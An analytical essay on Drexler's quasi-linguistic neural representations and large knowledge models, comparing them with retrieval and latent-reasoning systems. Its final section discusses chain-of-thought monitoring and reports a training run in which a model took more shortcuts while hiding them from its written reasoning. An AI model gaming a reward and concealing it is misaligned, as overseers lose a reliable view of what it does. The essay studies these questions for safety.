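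Developers could require a system to consult the store before any important decision, even if it has distilled the content. The delay could be short. Drexler cites a retrieval time of 10 milliseconds for a DeepMind system that searched a very large body of text. Developers could also record which entries went into each distilled model, so that they would know which models to retrain when an entry is corrected. With such measures, Drexler's claim is reasonably strong for facts and explicit rules, but much weaker for skills and habits of judgement, which he expects to stay in neural networks.

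### Judging actions

The fourth benefit draws on the other three. Drexler describes a typical alignment problem as one in which an agent can predict the results of its actions but has no good way to assess the aspects of those results that people care about. He proposes that the agent come up with several actions, predict the outcome of each, have a model of human values assess the outcomes, and take those assessments into account when choosing. If the value model were well informed, correctable and based on human concepts, the agent's choices should improve.

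This argument leaves out why the agent would act on the assessments. A system can accurately predict that people would hate an outcome and still pursue it, so developers have to make the value model govern the agent's choices. A QNR store could improve the value model without making that any easier.

Errors in the value model also matter more as the agent considers more options. Suppose the model scores each plan as

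$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and all the plans are in fact equally good. The best-scoring of 10 plans will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 points better. The agent ends up picking the plans that the model is most wrong about. Real plans do differ in value, which softens the effect, but a capable planner may also find strange plans unlike anything in the human writing that the value model learned from, where its errors are probably larger. People would have to review the chosen plan as well as the value model, which fits the emphasis on evaluating proposals in Drexler's later comment.

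### Definition and drift

Another commenter asked Drexler for a brief mathematical definition of a QNR, and could not see how he had defined a syntax over embeddings that generalised formal logic and natural language. No one in the thread answered the question.

The data structure itself is easy to define, as a set of nodes $V$, a set of links $E$, and two functions that attach vectors to them:

$$f: V \to \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad g: E \to \mathbb{R}^k$$

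where $\mathbb{R}^d$ is the set of all lists of $d$ numbers, and $g$ is optional. But this definition includes a graph of random vectors. Formal logic also has rules for which strings of symbols count as statements and which steps from one statement to another preserve truth. Drexler leaves the equivalent rules for QNRs to training. So QNRs generalise logic as a way of writing things down, but they don't automatically inherit its guarantees. An inspector could not check a chain of reasoning in QNRs against a rulebook, and would have to study how the networks that read the graphs actually use them.

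The lack of a crisp definition also confused other readers. One commenter on McCluskey's review had pictured each QNR as a network that detects one concept in a video, with "dog", "cat" and "X fighting Y" combining into a detector for a dog and a cat fighting. The commenter could not see how this would produce a graph of a Wikipedia article. McCluskey thought the picture was partly right but that Drexler had more general rules of combination in mind, and admitted that he had no clear answer to this kind of confusion. After reading more of Drexler's report, the commenter understood some of what Drexler meant but still could not define the core idea.

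A third commenter on Drexler's post pointed out that neither the post nor the 2021 prospectus mentioned drift. Word meanings change as knowledge grows, and researchers have found that neural representations in mice also shift over time. Drexler did not reply to this in the thread either.

Retraining the network that writes the vectors would cause some drift. If every monthly update turned a concept's vector by 10 degrees in a random direction, its cosine with the original vector would fall to about 0.83 after a year and 0.48 after four years. Old entries would get harder to find until developers converted them. Conversion does not help when the concept itself changes. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and a store that overwrote its "planet" node with the new definition would make older texts about nine planets look mistaken.

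Drift is a safety problem because people would rely on earlier inspections. An inspector might find that a certain vector in the value model stands for harm. If that vector then shifts a little with each update, the value model could change substantially without anyone editing it. Developers would need to repeat the inspections or keep fixed versions for comparison.

### McCluskey's case for QNRs

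McCluskey was Drexler's most thorough and most favourable reader. He thought QNRs would make AI easier to understand because the difficulty would grow more slowly as the amount of knowledge increased. In a model like GPT-3, whose parameters mix all its knowledge together, he expected the difficulty of finding a particular belief to grow roughly in proportion to the knowledge stored. A QNR store would keep its knowledge in many smaller pieces, some tied to ordinary words or to larger ideas such as the main claims of a book. He guessed that the difficulty of understanding one piece would grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

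If a store grew from a million concepts to a billion, proportional growth would make the task 1,000 times harder, while logarithmic growth would make it 1.5 times harder ($\log_2$ rises from about 20 to 30). McCluskey put a question mark after his guess, and it is more convincing for finding a concept than for understanding it. A good index can find one entry among a billion in about 30 steps, but the meaning of that entry may depend on many others that link to it. Checking the whole store for dangerous content would still take at least 1,000 times as much work.

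It seemed to him that dividing a neural network into modules people can understand involves more overhead than dividing ordinary software, partly because QNRs would need a standard semantic space to keep vectors compatible between systems. He said he lacked the expertise to judge how serious an obstacle this was.

McCluskey also worried that a good store of QNRs would probably help an agent learn faster if someone built one. QNRs improve the knowledge available to AI systems without making the software more like an agent, so they could in principle let the industry create more value without needing risky designs. The outcome would depend largely on whether developers' incentives led them to build agents. He had slight concerns that publicising the idea would speed up AI development, though he expected other researchers to arrive at it independently.

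McCluskey wrote that his review was "very much pushing the limits of my understanding", had taken him months, and probably contained several times as many mistakes as his average post. In a later comment on Drexler's post, he said he still thought that QNRs would lead to more comprehensible systems and would help alignment somewhat more than they sped up AI's capabilities.

### A small readership

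Few people took up the argument. The post drew three comments on the Alignment Forum, including a reply from Drexler. It drew several more on LessWrong, a larger discussion site that shares posts with the forum, and one of those suggested changing the abbreviation to QLNR. By 2024, the post's page listed twelve links from other posts and comments. One came from McCluskey's review, and two came from copies of the same essay on different sites.

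LessWrong's users vote each year on which older posts have proved most valuable. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached the final vote, and Drexler's ranked 151st among the 161 that received a positive score. A post needed only two preliminary votes and one written review to reach the final vote.

The ranking measures interest among LessWrong's users and is weak evidence of whether Drexler was right. His style may have put some readers off. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay by someone who had followed his work for more than a decade, concedes that his writing can be "tricky or frustrating", and a commenter there complained that one of his later pieces used big metaphors instead of mechanisms. McCluskey found the 2021 report long and hard to read, and doubted that his own summary had persuaded many people to try it.

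## Later versions and comparable systems, 2022 to 2026

Drexler's 2022 safety post also contains a forecast that doesn't depend on QNRs. He expected more and more AI systems to keep detailed knowledge in external stores and use their parameters for common sense and skills they constantly needed. By then, language models had memorised telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi. Drexler found it implausible that training a trillion parameters was the best way to store the 824th digit. He saw QNR stores as a possible upgrade to stores of ordinary text.

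### The forecast and RETRO

Some of Drexler's best evidence came from RETRO, a DeepMind model that had just been described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021). RETRO has a database of almost two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), split into chunks of 64, and each chunk has an embedding as its key. As the model writes, it embeds the latest 64 tokens and finds the chunks with the closest keys. It then uses those chunks, and the text that followed each one in its original document, to predict what comes next.

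The paper's main result is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of test texts, with 1/25 of the parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues made this comparison indirectly, by testing a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters against Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, and Gopher, with 280 billion. They chose these models because both beat GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO beat them on most parts, though retrieval did not help with a set of mathematics problems.

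Some of the gain came from finding the test text itself in the database. On one test made of Wikipedia articles, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) was 23 without a database, 19 with Wikipedia as the database, and 3.9 with the full database, which still contained passages that overlapped with the test. But retrieval also helped with Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete, so copying doesn't explain all of the gain.

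RETRO is weaker evidence that knowledge would move out of the parameters. With retrieval switched off, it did almost as well as an ordinary model of its size, so its parameters probably held nearly as much knowledge as that model's. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches relevant passages from an external store before it answers, became one of the most successful ways to give models outside knowledge. But according to *Co-LMLM* (2026), RAG usually leaves the knowledge in their parameters largely intact. *Co-LMLM* describes a model closer to Drexler's forecast. During the model's main training, factual passages go into an external index, and the model learns when to look them up.

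External stores spread, mostly as a supplement to what models had already memorised. They held mainly text, as in RETRO, where the keys are vectors but the values are text.

### Large knowledge models

In 2025 Drexler proposed replacing the text as well. He calls the result a large knowledge model (LKM), and describes it in *LLMs and Beyond* and in an essay titled *Large Knowledge Models*. (He notes that another proposal with the same name is quite different. It uses language models to enhance symbolic reasoning.)

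An LKM would translate text into bundles of embeddings with links to the sources. When a language model needed information, similarity search in a vector database would find the relevant bundles, and the model would take their embeddings directly as input. Drexler calls this "latent-space RAG". In ordinary RAG, the model has to interpret a passage again every time it reads it, often without the surrounding text. Drexler also thinks meaning degrades whenever a system combines several ideas and puts the result back into words, much as a number loses precision with repeated rounding.

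People or programs could add and remove bundles without retraining any model. The system could combine compatible bundles and save the results of its reasoning as new bundles that link back to their premises. Drexler wants the store to represent what people claim to know, including the evidence and the disputes, and expects this to favour the truth. For example, far more evidence supports the scientific measurements of the Earth's shape than supports flat-earth theories. He expects many competing stores, some private.

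Much of this comes from the QNR proposal: learned vectors, an external store, similarity search, and knowledge that systems refine as they accumulate it. The main change is that graphs play a smaller role. The QNR graph about Maria's boat has a link that identifies the seller. In an LKM, the embeddings in a bundle would have to convey who sold what, and the language model would infer it as it does internally for ordinary sentences. Bundles can refer to other bundles, but these references connect larger pieces of knowledge. Drexler would use explicit graphs as a complement, to keep track of large sets of named things and their relationships, because vector databases do this badly.

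This makes an LKM easier to build with existing language models, but it weakens the 2022 argument for interpretability, which relied on separate parts of a graph having separate meanings. Someone inspecting a bundle may find no "seller" link. Source links make up for some of this, but they don't require vectors. For example, *ExplicitLM* (Yu and Zheng, 2025) gave a language model a memory bank of about a million readable text entries that people could inspect and change directly. The case for storing vectors therefore depends on whether models use them better than text.

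### Facts as vectors

Microsoft's *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a small scale. It starts with facts that have three parts: a name, a property and a value. For example, the name could be that of a restaurant, the property its purpose, and the value a description of that purpose. An encoder turns the name and property into a key vector and the value into a second vector. Small trained adapters then convert both vectors into the form that a language model uses internally.

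The language model looks up these facts through attention, the same operation it uses to look back at earlier words. At each position $n$ in the question, attention computes a weighted average:

$$y_n = \frac{\sum_m e^{a_{nm}}\,\tilde v_m + \sum_{i \le n} e^{b_{ni}}\,v_i}{\sum_m e^{a_{nm}} + \sum_{i \le n} e^{b_{ni}}}$$

Here $\tilde v_m$ is the value vector of fact $m$, and $a_{nm}$ measures how well the fact's key matches the model's query vector. The other terms are the equivalents for the words of the question. With thousands of facts, the first sum would outweigh the terms for the question, so KBLaM multiplies each fact's weight by $100/M$, where $M$ is the number of facts.

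The facts don't interact with one another, so the computation and memory needed grow in proportion to their number, and changing a fact means replacing one pair of vectors. Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 facts into a model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor. When they put the facts in the prompt as text, the processor ran out of memory beyond about 200 facts. On made-up facts like those in its training, KBLaM answered about as well as the model did with the facts in its prompt. It did worse on facts from the energy company Enron's emails, though still better than the model without the stored facts. It also tends to lose exact names and numbers, because each value must fit in a fixed-size vector.

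A KBLaM fact is much like one link in a QNR graph, and people can edit each fact separately. But facts can't share a node, so if fifty facts mention Maria's boat and it turns out to be a barge, someone has to correct all fifty. KBLaM's vectors come from short English phrases, so it doesn't test whether a machine language can express more than English.

Some systems from 2026 are closer in form to Drexler's proposals. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) describes a memory that encodes each link of a graph, together with the two things it connects, as a vector $u_i$. It scores the link against a question's vector $v$ as $s_i = v^\top W u_i$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, and retrieves the few highest-scoring links. *Memorilla* (2026) is more like an LKM. Its store doesn't depend on any particular language model, and for each question it produces embeddings that an unmodified model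 can read. It is meant to complement text retrieval, which is still useful when exact evidence matters. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), the model receives a graph of a user's history as a handful of vectors. Accuracy peaked at around 16 vectors.

These designs are still in the minority. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026) notes that most explicit memories for language models operate on text or symbols. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems, treats the advantage of graphs as unproven. Graphs make relationships easier to inspect, but one wrong link can cause errors in many later searches. A graph is worth maintaining only if it gives more reliable results than simpler text retrieval.

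### Sentences and thoughts as vectors

Other researchers have replaced words with latent representations in models' reading, writing and reasoning. Drexler cites this work as a sign that AI is moving into latent space. But it grew out of other research, such as work on translation and written reasoning, and its resemblance to QNRs is not evidence that he influenced it.

Meta's Large Concept Model predicts whole sentences. One network turns each sentence into a vector, the main model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a third network turns the prediction back into text. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 142 billion English sentences. Because similar sentences in 200 languages get similar vectors, it could also summarise news in languages it had never trained on.

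Its results were mixed. On English news summaries it scored 23.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, compared with 20.7 for Meta's Llama model of similar size. Across the six tested languages that both models officially supported, its lead was smaller, at 20.2 to 19.7. On another set of news summaries, it scored 0.68 on an automatic test of fluency, compared with 0.94 for Llama and 0.99 for the human-written summaries. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that it was far from matching the best models of the time.

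Its weaknesses bear on Drexler's argument that vectors suit neural learning because they can change by tiny amounts. Many different sentences could come next in a text, and a model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict their average, which may not correspond to any sentence. To get good results, the researchers had to use diffusion, a method from image generation that gradually refines random noise. Some vectors were also fragile, so that a small change made them decode into something quite different. The most fragile typically represented links, references and numbers. Since a fact like "flight 417" doesn't vary smoothly as a vector does, a QNR store could keep such items as ordinary symbols next to the vectors.

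The Large Concept Model uses learned vectors that aren't tied to any one language, but it has no graph and no lasting store. It works on a plain sequence of vectors, a structure Drexler had doubted was a good template for a machine language.

Coconut, also from Meta, trains language models to reason in vectors (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). Language models usually reason by writing a chain of thought, a series of steps in words. A Coconut model can instead feed its last internal vector back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Training starts with written steps and replaces them one at a time with vectors.

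On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of statements, this method raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97.0%. But the same gradual training reached 95.5% without vector thoughts and 96.6% with meaningless filler tokens instead, so almost all of the improvement came from the training schedule. The vectors helped more on school mathematics problems, where the model got 34.1% correct, compared with 21.6% and 24.1% for the two controls. Written reasoning was still better, at 42.9%, though it took about three times as many steps. Training with vectors from the start gave only 14.4%, so the model needed examples of written reasoning to learn to reason without words.

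Coconut's thoughts are differentiable, as Drexler wanted. But they disappear once the model has answered, so nothing accumulates for other systems to use.

### Messages between models

Drexler also wanted different systems to share a medium. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026) found that in deployed systems, agents built from language models still exchanged information only as text, because text is the only representation all models have in common.

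Most of the experimental alternatives send parts of the key-value cache, the vectors a model computes for each token it reads and uses as it writes. One model can then use what another has computed from a text without waiting for it to write a message. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, report an adapter that sends a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. The adapter was 8.5 times as fast as sending text and raised the share of answers that matched exactly by 23%. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), cache-based messages outperformed both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and models when the receiver couldn't see the sender's material.

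These results support using vectors as a medium of exchange, but a better score doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. Coconut's filler tokens are a reason for caution about that inference. *Draft-KV* (2026) tests this directly by checking whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message arrives.

Most of the methods link particular models. Reusing one model's cache in another tends to fail without training. If every pair of models needed an adapter in each direction, ten models would need 90 adapters. With a common medium, each model would need one adapter for reading and one for writing, or 20 in total. This is an argument for something like QNRs, but the medium would have to stay stable as models change. English is already such a medium, and it needs no adapters.

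### Machines that write in words

In 2022 Drexler still thought that a natural language for literate machines was unlikely to resemble a human one. He started from the premise that language models could not write things worth keeping, which is no longer true. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) from the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language for proofs. Other mathematicians or machines can build on a checked proof without trusting its author.

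So machines can be literate in Drexler's sense without a new medium. Lean is nearly the opposite of a QNR because it uses exact symbols with a fixed grammar. Its strict rules make proof checking possible.

Mathematics is a favourable case because few other subjects have anything like a proof checker. A biologist describing how thousands of proteins interact may get more from vectors than a mathematician. These models also compute internally in vectors, as Drexler often points out, and write only their results in symbols. His claim that vectors could be a better medium for some knowledge is still open, but the stronger claim that machines need their own language to build reliable knowledge looks wrong.

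### What people can check

Better performance would have to be weighed against a loss of readability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader of Drexler, has asked how LKMs would affect transparency compared with chains of thought in ordinary language, and what people should do about it now.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for keeping models' reasoning readable. On hard problems, current models use their written reasoning as working memory, so some of the important steps have to appear in the text. A person or another program can read it and sometimes catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts. Korbak and colleagues accept that this monitoring is imperfect and easy to lose. A model that reasons in vectors would not need to write the steps down, so they ask developers to consider the loss of monitoring when choosing a new design.

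Developers can also lose the benefit when the model still reasons in words. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The reasoning was still readable, but it had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Google cites this run to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same could happen to a program that translates vectors into English if developers penalise the system in training for what the translation shows.

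Coconut's vectors are temporary, but people can interpret some of them. Hao and colleagues turned some back into words and found intermediate results of a calculation. They also stopped the model partway and made it finish in words. On one puzzle, this showed that the model represented several possible routes at once and gave the route it initially ranked highest a probability of only 0.33. A vector that combines several routes has no single faithful translation and no source to compare it with. It is also lost when the model finishes unless someone records it.

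A stored vector with a link to its source allows different checks. Suppose an LKM has a bundle about a bridge, linked to an engineer's report that gives the weight limit as 40 tonnes. Someone inspecting the LKM can open the report, see when the bundle last changed, and delete the bundle to find out which answers depend on it. The link doesn't guarantee that the vectors represent the report correctly, and KBLaM's trouble with exact numbers suggests that "40" could come out as "44". Drexler's bundles can also refer to ordinary data, so the limit could be stored as an exact number. Even then, the inspector would know what information was available to the model, but not how the model used it. KBLaM's attention weights show which facts it drew on most, but they don't explain why it reached its answer.

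Storing knowledge as vectors therefore reduces transparency less than reasoning in vectors does. A model could read from an LKM and still write out its reasoning, which people could monitor as they do now. The risk is greater with the cumulative reasoning that Drexler wants, because a system could reason in vectors and save its conclusions as new bundles. The links would identify the premises, but nobody could read the steps from the premises to the conclusions. Developers could require a written derivation for each new bundle and check it against the sources, while taking care not to train the model to write derivations that merely look good.
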